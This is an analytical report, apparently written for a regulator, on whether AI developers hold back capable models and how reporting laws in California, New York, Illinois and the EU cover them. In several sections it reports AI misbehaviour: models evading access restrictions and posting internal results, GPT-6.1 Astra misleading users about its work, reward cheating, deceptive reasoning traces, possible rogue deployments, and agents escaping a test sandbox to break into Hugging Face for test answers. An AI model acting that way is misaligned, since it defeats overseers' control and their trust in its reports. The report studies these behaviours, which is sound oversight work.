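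METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic's compute could still have been growing. Growth of fourfold a year both before and after October 2025, for example, could explain steady progress in both periods but not a doubling of the pace.

Counting large training runs would have missed the acceleration even with perfect information, because the pace of improvement changed while compute kept growing at the same rate. Anthropic later said that most of its 2026 models used modest amounts of compute, which also suggests that such counts can miss progress.

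METR guesses that about 80 percent of the acceleration came from using AI in research, with other causes playing a large part in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the extra progress, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help. METR calls this estimate very uncertain. Researchers told METR that AI was helping mainly as an assistant and was not yet making the most important contributions to training on its own.

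Staff gave much higher figures for their own productivity. In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, those using the most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort. A gain for individuals also doesn't carry over fully to a company. If AI makes half of a project 12 times faster and leaves the other half as slow as before, the whole project goes only about 1.85 times faster:

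1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.85

METR (2026) had raised similar objections in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. It found that a staff survey offered little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty people have in judging such effects. It also found that the report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. Staff surveys are among the easiest internal data for a company to publish, and a regulator should probably give them the least weight.

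METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress within 12 months, such as limits on data, algorithms or compute. It found no significant ones, but its understanding changed several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in that finding.

### The public and private versions of one report

In August, Anthropic published a risk report that covered the speedup from AI. METR, which also read a private version, said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

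According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its private central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

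Anthropic's public wording agreed with its central estimate, so calling it false would be unfair. But a reader could take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3 or 1.5, and would not learn that Anthropic considered a figure above 2 plausible. Anthropic resembled the salesman in Milgrom's theory, who can be vague but never says anything false. A sceptical reader would have asked why Anthropic compared the speedup with 2 instead of giving a number, and would have guessed that the speedup was close to 2.

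The difference mattered because such a speedup is important under Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

### What Anthropic removed

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether its findings depended on that material. Its findings did depend on the redacted material, which included most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

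Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially harmful and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That, he wrote, would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and promised a report in the coming weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of how fast it was progressing.

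Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, suspects that the full METR report contains log-perplexity figures for Anthropic's models, though he has no inside information. He argues that such figures can't be very sensitive commercially if OpenAI was willing to publish its own. This is a fair objection to withholding a curve of results, from which a rival could learn that a better model is possible. It is a weaker objection to withholding the methods, which OpenAI didn't publish either, because they might help a rival build that model.

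Anthropic's silence about its own curve that November also had a possible legal explanation. It had just sold shares to the public, and thezvi notes that until 14 December it was in a "quiet period", when new disclosures can create legal trouble. Investors might have asked why an important figure was missing from the share sale documents. Anthropic did publish a curve before the end of the year. Anyone who took its November silence as a sign of a hidden breakthrough would have given too little weight to securities law.

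Because of the redactions, the public can't inspect most of the evidence, but can learn what METR concluded after inspecting it. METR acknowledges that people must therefore rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. thezvi reads the report as hinting that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. The regulator should give weight to METR's conclusion, but shouldn't treat the redacted evidence as decisive.

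### METR's review of four companies

METR had taken a broader approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model produces as it works through a problem). Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress.

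METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running without human knowledge or permission. It examined the agents' means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious attempts to stop it. METR expected such deployments to become considerably harder to stop in the following months.

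A model can pose a risk while the public record is flat, because companies can use it internally, as they were already doing with these agents. METR also assessed each company as a whole at a fixed time, rather than waiting for a model release. System cards usually appear with releases, so a company that releases nothing may publish none for months. A regular review still produces information during such a gap, and METR planned another for late 2026.

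METR openly describes the arrangement's weaknesses. A company could withdraw without outsiders knowing at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company missing from the report withdrew, declined to take part or was never invited. In Dye's theory, this kind of doubt stops unravelling, because outsiders can't distinguish a company that is hiding bad news from one that is silent for innocent reasons. The four companies that stayed may also have had the least to worry about.

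Companies could also remove or anonymise facts about themselves. METR pointed out such changes only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it said no other changes were. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor important to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader commented below the summary that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation.

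The companies had no right to approve the final public report. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the work the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risk from AI development so far. METR is judging its own work, but the access was unusual. The main limitation for the regulator's question is that METR was studying what agents might do, and its summary doesn't give the number of capable models each company had.

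### Why two companies can't settle the question

OpenAI's curve and METR's work at Anthropic are much better evidence than a count of announced models, but they cover only two companies. Both companies had at least one newer model in-house that the public couldn't use. Even if the two had been chosen at random, this result would be compatible, by the usual 5 percent standard, with as few as 22 percent of developers having such a model, since 0.22 × 0.22 is about 0.05.

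Both companies also chose to open their records, OpenAI to promote shared limits on development and Anthropic because it expected its progress to keep accelerating. A developer that was illegally hiding a model would have had good reason not to volunteer. The two cases are therefore very little evidence of how common concealment is, and they may make the industry look more open than it is.

The two sets of data also measure different things. OpenAI's curve covers pretraining and misses most of what post-training adds, while Anthropic's index measures the abilities of finished models, whatever produced them. If OpenAI had published only an index like Anthropic's, its flat years would have looked like steady progress. OpenAI attributes its recent fall in log-perplexity mainly to earlier research and investment, while METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Both could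 be right because they describe different companies and different parts of development, so an average of the two would not accurately describe either company.

Google DeepMind, xAI and the leading Chinese developers could differ from both. Some may be short of chips, and others may have put more of their compute into large pretraining runs. A regulator who wanted to generalise would need the same measurements from all of them over the same period, including those that would rather not provide them. Even then, the regulator couldn't tell a developer's motives from scores and compute figures. Anthropic's Model 2 would have the same benchmark score whether the company was holding it back out of caution or still getting it ready for sale.

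## Models that were held back and the reasons given

Anthropic said in a risk report published on 14 August 2026 that it had no plans to release a model called Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely trains and doesn't intend to release, so its stated reason was neither caution nor unfinished preparation for sale. The name and timing suggest that this is the model METR later studied. If so, ordinary delay doesn't explain why customers never got it.

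For each held-back model, the regulator can ask what reason the developer gave, who outside the company could confirm it, whether staff went on using the model, and what withholding it cost. Anthropic's staff used Model 2 "heavily" for coding, long autonomous tasks and producing data. The only known outside source is METR, which saw the model's test scores. Withholding it may have cost little in lost sales, since Model 2 was apparently a smaller step up than Mythos had been from Opus 4.6. These answers leave the motive unclear. Anthropic may have thought the gain too small to justify a launch, or may have preferred to keep a useful research tool to itself.

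Anthropic also admitted that it was less confident than before about the model's risks, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in ability. Anthropic could easily have claimed it was being cautious but didn't, which makes its duller explanation somewhat more believable.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The public first learned of Claude Mythos through an accidental leak. SmarterX's *Anthropic's Most Powerful Model Accidentally Leaked* relays a Fortune report that Anthropic had left roughly 3,000 unpublished files open to anyone, including draft blog posts and documents about the model. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a preview version and limited access to more than 40 organisations because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) adds that Anthropic expected other companies to release models with similar abilities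 within 6 to 18 months and wanted to warn the security industry.

The partners could test whether the model was as good at hacking as Anthropic claimed, but they couldn't learn from their access why Anthropic had shut everyone else out. *Release tension* (2026) points to a commercial advantage in restricting access, since exclusivity is good marketing. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank on the first list, and within days the board of an Asian lender had called in its chief executive to explain how the bank could get access too.

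By June, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic had just extended access to Mythos Preview to more than 200 companies and governments. It also offered the preview's users an upgrade to a newer model, Mythos 5, and launched Fable 5, a widely available model with safeguards that block some security work, including legitimate work. A careful company might widen access this way as it learned more about the risks, but a company using scarcity to sell would do much the same as demand grew. The cost of withholding Mythos Preview is just as hard to interpret, because Anthropic gave up public sales but gained publicity and a queue of large customers.

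### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI's long-horizon model is a clearer case of restraint, because the company withdrew its own staff's access to it. OpenAI designed this unnamed model to work alone for very long periods, and announced in May 2026 that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited use inside the company, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's tests hadn't anticipated. In one case it got round restrictions on outside access and publicly posted results it had been told to share only within the company.

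OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and built a monitor that follows whole tasks, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something forbidden. It then restored limited access. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes an OpenAI employee known as Roon, who said the company had taken down a well-loved system "at expense to internal acceleration". The withdrawal points to caution rather than secrecy for advantage, since a developer that wanted a private research tool would have had no reason to take it away from its researchers.

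Outsiders can confirm part of OpenAI's account. The model had posted its results to a public contest to train small language models. Other contestants saw the entry before OpenAI removed it, and several later records in the contest cite it. But only OpenAI tested the new safeguards. It replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, found that the safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and judged those they missed to be minor.

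Transformer calculates that OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose the public posting. In the meantime, the company praised the model's mathematics without mentioning its misbehaviour, much like the senders in the experiment by Jin and colleagues. Anyone who took this silence to mean internal testing was going smoothly would have been wrong.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes a statement by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), citing the Wall Street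 Journal, reports that the model misled users about what it had and hadn't done more often than its predecessor. It also started tasks without asking and tried to use outside tools where that might be unsafe.

The Journal reported the story first, but the account of the tests came from inside OpenAI. The account is believable, since few companies would falsely claim that their new product lies to its users. But it doesn't quite establish restraint, because a model that misreports its own work is also a bad product. A company with no interest in safety might have held it back for another few weeks to fix it.

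OpenAI faced conflicting outside pressures. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to persuade investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models were safe.

According to InfoCity, OpenAI intended to put the withheld model's base through more reinforcement learning and build further GPT-6 models from it. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the shelving. OpenAI had lost ground in the meantime. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had launched at a lower price. On the combined index of Artificial Analysis, a company that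 tests AI models, GPT-6 Astra scored about 57 points, compared with 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 65 for Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62. Nobody can say how far GPT-6.1 would have closed the gap with the two rival models.

| Model | Reason given | What outsiders could confirm | Use inside the company | Cost of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 (Anthropic) | Exploratory model, not meant for release | METR saw its scores | Heavy | Lost sales, perhaps small |
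| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Skill at hacking | More than 40 partners could try it | Staff used its successor, Mythos 5, heavily by August | Lost public sales, offset by publicity |
| Long-horizon model (OpenAI) | Unwanted actions during internal use | Contestants saw one of the incidents | Stopped, then restored under monitoring | Slower research |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Unauthorised behaviour and misleading reports to users | The press confirmed the shelving, not the test results | OpenAI planned further training on its base | Rivals ahead for some weeks |

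### Pauses in training

Every model in the table already existed when its developer decided not to release it. Both companies also announced pauses in training, a form of restraint in development, in the second half of 2026.

OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks in August, including part of the training for GPT-6 Astra, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI says it did so because its agents had broken into Hugging Face and because there were early signs that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI also moved resources towards safety.

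A second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. NPR instead links the pause to the disclosure that OpenAI's agents had entered government websites without authorisation. Both may have contributed. OpenAI has since built a system that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

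Anthropic's delay is longer. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining its next flagship model from November to January, at least six weeks. He said no safety incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to safety, security and compliance, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. Amodei acknowledged in a note that smaller research projects were continuing and would make up some of the lost time.

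An outsider could hardly check any of this, because the freed chips could do other work and use about as much electricity as before. The reassignment of engineers is a little more convincing than the announcement, because faking a move of that many people would be expensive and their colleagues would notice.

These pauses can't explain the flat count from the first section. The record for the largest known training run had stood since July 2025, and OpenAI's first pause came 13 months later. Its two pauses together lasted 25 days, and neither stopped all training. Anthropic's delay could keep one large model out of the count for an extra six weeks, but it began after the period in question.

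The delay is also short given Anthropic's recent speed. At the doubled pace METR estimated, a year that lost six full weeks of progress would still bring as much improvement as 92 weeks did before.

### Calls for a common pace

Leaders at both companies say that one developer can't slow down much alone. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) reports that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. The signatories asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for regulating the pace of AI development, but they didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

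Amodei went further in September with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026) quotes him as writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He added that this didn't mean halting training or technical progress. The essay was a poor guide to what Anthropic was doing. Axios had reported in August that the company wasn't slowing development broadly, and METR, whose work covered the weeks before and after the essay, found an acceleration.

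The later proposals are more specific. On 22 November, Pachocki suggested that developers agree not to pass a common limit on capability until they can monitor their models better. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) stresses that he announced no agreement or rule. Eight days later, in the essay that disclosed Anthropic's delay, Amodei called for a federal law requiring companies to assess risks before each training run, before using a model internally and before selling it. The law would also require outside audits and let a regulator ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous.

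OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement within hours. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they want adjustable limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, measured by perplexity and other tests. They left open who would enforce the limits.

OpenAI argues that it lost ground during its own pause, when it couldn't know whether rivals were applying comparable standards. That is a real obstacle to slowing down, and common rules could remove it. Until such rules exist, the proposals are weak evidence of restraint at either company, because a developer that expects no agreement can call for one without giving anything up.

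### What employees told Axios

On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios published claims from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Infobae's summary, they said both companies had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones, and many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some thought the problem had a technical fix, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. A third option under discussion was to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

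The sources gave two technical reasons for holding models back. More capable models get better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning. Researchers had also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch misconduct, but the most advanced models now showed less of that reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it.

Outside evidence supports the claims about ability. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, with help from a research version of Claude. The communities behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and its library Mathlib said they had verified it. Exame rightly adds that a correct proof does not show whether the model is safe for other uses.

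The claims about control have less support, although OpenAI's own account of its long-horizon model fits them. Two dozen sources are weaker evidence than the number suggests, because people who sat in the same meetings aren't independent witnesses, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that Axios named none of the employees who feared that executives would put profit before safety, and included no response from executives to that charge.

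OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. According to Business Today, Anthropic's example was a delay in pretraining a recent model, probably the one that Amodei announced six days later.

Anthropic's first point is a serious objection to the internal-only option, because one of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July was pre-release and unavailable to customers.

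Neither company announced a general halt to releases, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 a week earlier. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a lawsuit in which California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI had 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and that its culture puts growth ahead of safety. No court has ruled on these allegations.

The same article reports that OpenAI has agreed to let four organisations, including METR, assess its safety work from inside. One of them, Apollo Research, will see some unreleased models. This access could eventually provide better evidence than anonymous interviews, but it is limited. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees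 and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

### When governments cause the delay

Developers don't always decide alone whether to hold back a model. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. For each release, the researchers checked whether the EU and the UK got the model later than the United States or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

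Companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of the releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. These are roughly 41 and 26 releases, which add up to about the report's total of 68 cases, so a model held back in both places apparently counts twice. The report tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of compute, missing language support or an unfinished product.

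Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies had trained on personal data. It affected models that handle images, sound or video more often than text models. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays, but its rules for general-purpose models only came into force in August 2025 and weren't enforceable during the period studied. Meta had the highest share of releases that were late or missing in the EU, at about 26 percent.

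The attributions are the weakest part of the study, which hasn't been peer reviewed. A company that isn't ready to launch in Europe may find it convenient to blame the law, and public sources often repeat its explanation. The study also compares Europe with the United States, so it leaves out models that developers held back everywhere. It does show that a count of released models can depend on the observer's location, but this has rarely involved the best models. Users in the EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the top-ranked model, though software developers there could use it from the start.

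For the first five months of 2026, the researchers found no public release that was late in Europe, but they found several models that went only to selected users. American policy may now matter more. The report says US export controls led Anthropic to pull both Fable and the restricted version of Mythos. The Information reported that OpenAI would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and described staggered releases as a new normal after the Trump administration's showdown with Anthropic. Government pressure is therefore a seventh explanation for a missing model, and a developer that holds a model back to comply may describe the decision as caution.

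### Which explanations the cases support

OpenAI's long-horizon model is good evidence that developers sometimes show restraint in releasing models, and GPT-6.1 Astra is fairly good evidence. In both cases the developer held the model back for weeks or months and kept it. The case of Mythos Preview fits caution and marketing about equally well. Model 2 could be a modest disappointment or a private tool. None of the four is a case of concealment.

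These cases do little to explain a flat visible count, because outsiders knew about all four models. Mythos Preview would have entered that count on the day it was announced if outsiders had known its training compute. Openly withholding a model does flatten the count of released models, which most customers and many forecasters follow.

The cases can't show how common each explanation is, because outsiders learned of most of them from the developers. A company has a reason to announce restraint, which makes it look responsible. It has less reason to mention a disappointing model, which is embarrassing, or an ordinary delay, which is dull. A model that a developer hides completely never becomes a case. Suppose developers held back ten models out of caution and illegally hid another ten. If they announced eight of the first group and a leak exposed one of the second, outsiders would count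 eight cases of caution and one of concealment, even though the two were equally common.

Leaks and anonymous sources correct this bias only slightly. The files that exposed Mythos came from a system for managing website content, where a company keeps what it plans to publish. A model that Anthropic meant to hide would probably not have been there. To get an unbiased sample, a regulator would need a list of every large model a developer trained in a given period.

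## What reporting laws require and what they leave out

The three American state laws on advanced AI, in California, New York and Illinois, require summaries of risk, reports of serious incidents, and public documents about models that developers release. None requires a developer to list every large model it has trained. The European Union comes closer by requiring developers to notify the authorities when a model's training compute passes a threshold, but it is unclear whether that duty covers a model that never leaves the company.

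### What each regime requires

| Regime | What triggers a report | Who receives it | When | Are unreleased models covered? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Risk assessment of internal use; critical safety incident; release | Office of Emergency Services; the public, for releases | Every three months; within 15 days; at release | Yes, through risk summaries and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
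| New York, RAISE Act | The same, plus registration of the developer | Department of Financial Services; the public, for releases | Every three months; within 72 hours; at release; registration before developing a model | As in California | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same, plus registration and a yearly audit | State emergency management agency and attorney general; the public, for releases | Every three months; within 72 hours; at release; audits from 2028 | As in California | Enacted in 2026 |
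| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP; placing a model on the market; serious incident | European Commission and its AI Office | Within two weeks; at market entry; within 2 to 15 days | Partly, and the boundary is untested | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Planned or ongoing training above 10²⁶ operations | Commerce Department | Continuously | Yes | Revoked in January 2025 |

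The state laws share most of their wording. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties fall on developers of such models whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. These thresholds are materially identical in all three states, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

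In California, a developer only has to publish a transparency report once it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. The report covers things like the model's intended uses, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. Nobody has to publish the training compute. Sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation isn't deployment, so a developer can let METR test a model without publishing anything. But Anthropic probably did deploy Claude Mythos Preview in the legal sense when it gave the model to more than 40 organisations, provided the model was above the threshold.

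A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or a model evading control. Developers file every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. In New York, they must agree on any other schedule with the regulator, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

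An official would learn little about a flat model count from the summaries. The California law doesn't require developers to state in them how many models they have, how much compute they used, when staff started using a model or why it remains unreleased. A developer that carries out fewer assessments has fewer to summarise. Developers must publish a plan for managing the risks of internal use and follow it, but the law sets no minimum standard for the plan.

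*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* identifies further weaknesses in the California and New York laws. Both require a developer's plan to cover reviews before the developer uses a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". A company could also assess a model in January, then fine-tune it daily and give it new tools throughout February. If the company judged each change immaterial, it could avoid updating its disclosure even though the model had changed substantially.

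Quarterly reporting can miss a model's entire period of internal use. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, 42 days before announcing it. If deadlines come every 91 days and the internal period starts at a random point between them, the chance that a deadline falls within those 42 days is about 46 percent. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months, long enough to include at least one deadline.

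### Who can read the reports

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The public has no right to see the quarterly summaries, because they are exempt from the state's public records law, and SB 53 does not create a public register of who has filed one. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on critical safety incidents, using only anonymised and aggregated information. That report does not have to mention the summaries.

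California's Office must restrict the quarterly summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The law expressly lets it pass incident reports and employees' reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but that clause doesn't mention the summaries. A federal official trying to explain a flat model count might therefore be unable to get them, even if the Office knew about an important unreleased model.

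A developer may choose to publish more than the law requires. Anthropic publishes risk reports that cover internal models, although METR thought the August edition understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

The California law also helps separate non-disclosure from concealment. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer can say nothing about a model trained with 9×10²⁵ FLOP and stay within this law, but it is probably breaking the law if it tells the state that its internal models pose no serious risk while knowing that a 2×10²⁶ FLOP model does. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the minimum revenue that makes a developer "large".

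### Registration and audits

New York adds a register of developers. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years. The regulator can learn from these statements which companies to question, but not necessarily which models they have.

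Illinois also requires registration. Under an intermediate version of its law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, this requirement begins in January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the final law includes confidential quarterly summaries and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

The yearly independent audits matter more for held-back models, and Illinois is the only one of the three states to require them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They begin in 2028, or later for developers that qualify later. In the intermediate text, auditors can see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, but their task is to check compliance with the law. Since the law doesn't require an inventory of models, a developer could pass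 the audit without giving anyone a complete list of its models.

### Europe's notification rule and the American rule that lapsed

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or the developer learns that it will, so the Commission could hear about a model before its training ends. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a developer could argue that an unreleased model is still in that phase.

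*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* gives the opposing argument, that the Act covers many internal models. A company usually has to build a model into a larger system before staff can work with it. According to one of the Act's recitals, or explanatory passages, a model built into a system that the developer puts into service should count as placed on the market, and "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. However, the company might see using a model to speed up commercial AI research as development.

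The Code of Practice sets out how developers that sign it can comply with the Act. When they place a model on the market, they must submit a detailed Model Report with test results and a description of the model's abilities. For a model they use only internally, they mainly give the authorities a high-level description of their safety processes, along with reports of any serious incidents.

The United States once had a federal rule much closer to an inventory. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report planned and ongoing training of models above 10²⁶ operations, who held the finished models, how companies protected them, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and total computing power. These requirements applied whether or not a model was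 released. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the three state laws don't replace its duty to report training runs.

### How a threshold changes the count

A compute threshold can leave out capable models even when no developer is trying to stay under it. By Anthropic's count, most of its 2026 Claude models fell below 10²⁶ FLOP. If that count follows the state laws' definition, the quarterly summaries don't have to cover those models, however capable they are.

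A threshold can also influence what a developer trains. Suppose a company has pretrained a model with 8×10²⁵ FLOP and plans 3×10²⁵ of post-training. The total would be 1.1×10²⁶, enough to make it a frontier model. To stay below the threshold, the company could cut the post-training short or make two specialised models from the same base, one for coding and one for biology, with 1.5×10²⁵ FLOP of post-training each. On a natural reading of SB 53, each model's total would be 9.5×10²⁵ and neither would count as a frontier model, although the company would have done as much training as it first planned.

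A developer could also use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, since the law doesn't mention the compute used to produce such data. If the large model is over the threshold, the rules on internal use still cover it, but the smaller model, which customers use, may not be covered.

Outsiders would struggle to detect such choices, because the one-model and two-model versions differ by about 16 percent in compute per model, while even Epoch AI's "confident" estimates can be off by a factor of three. A group of models just below 10²⁶ FLOP might suggest that developers were avoiding the threshold, but only the developers' records could show that the group existed.

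Developers probably have little reason to distort their training to avoid the current state laws. The duties are light, and a company with one model above the threshold already has most of the necessary staff and procedures. Developers could have more reason if crossing a threshold triggered a costly audit or a ban on release. By January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the state law's definitions. One factor it must consider is whether people outside a company could verify that the law covers a model.

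### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, and OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. The agents escaped from an isolated test environment, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

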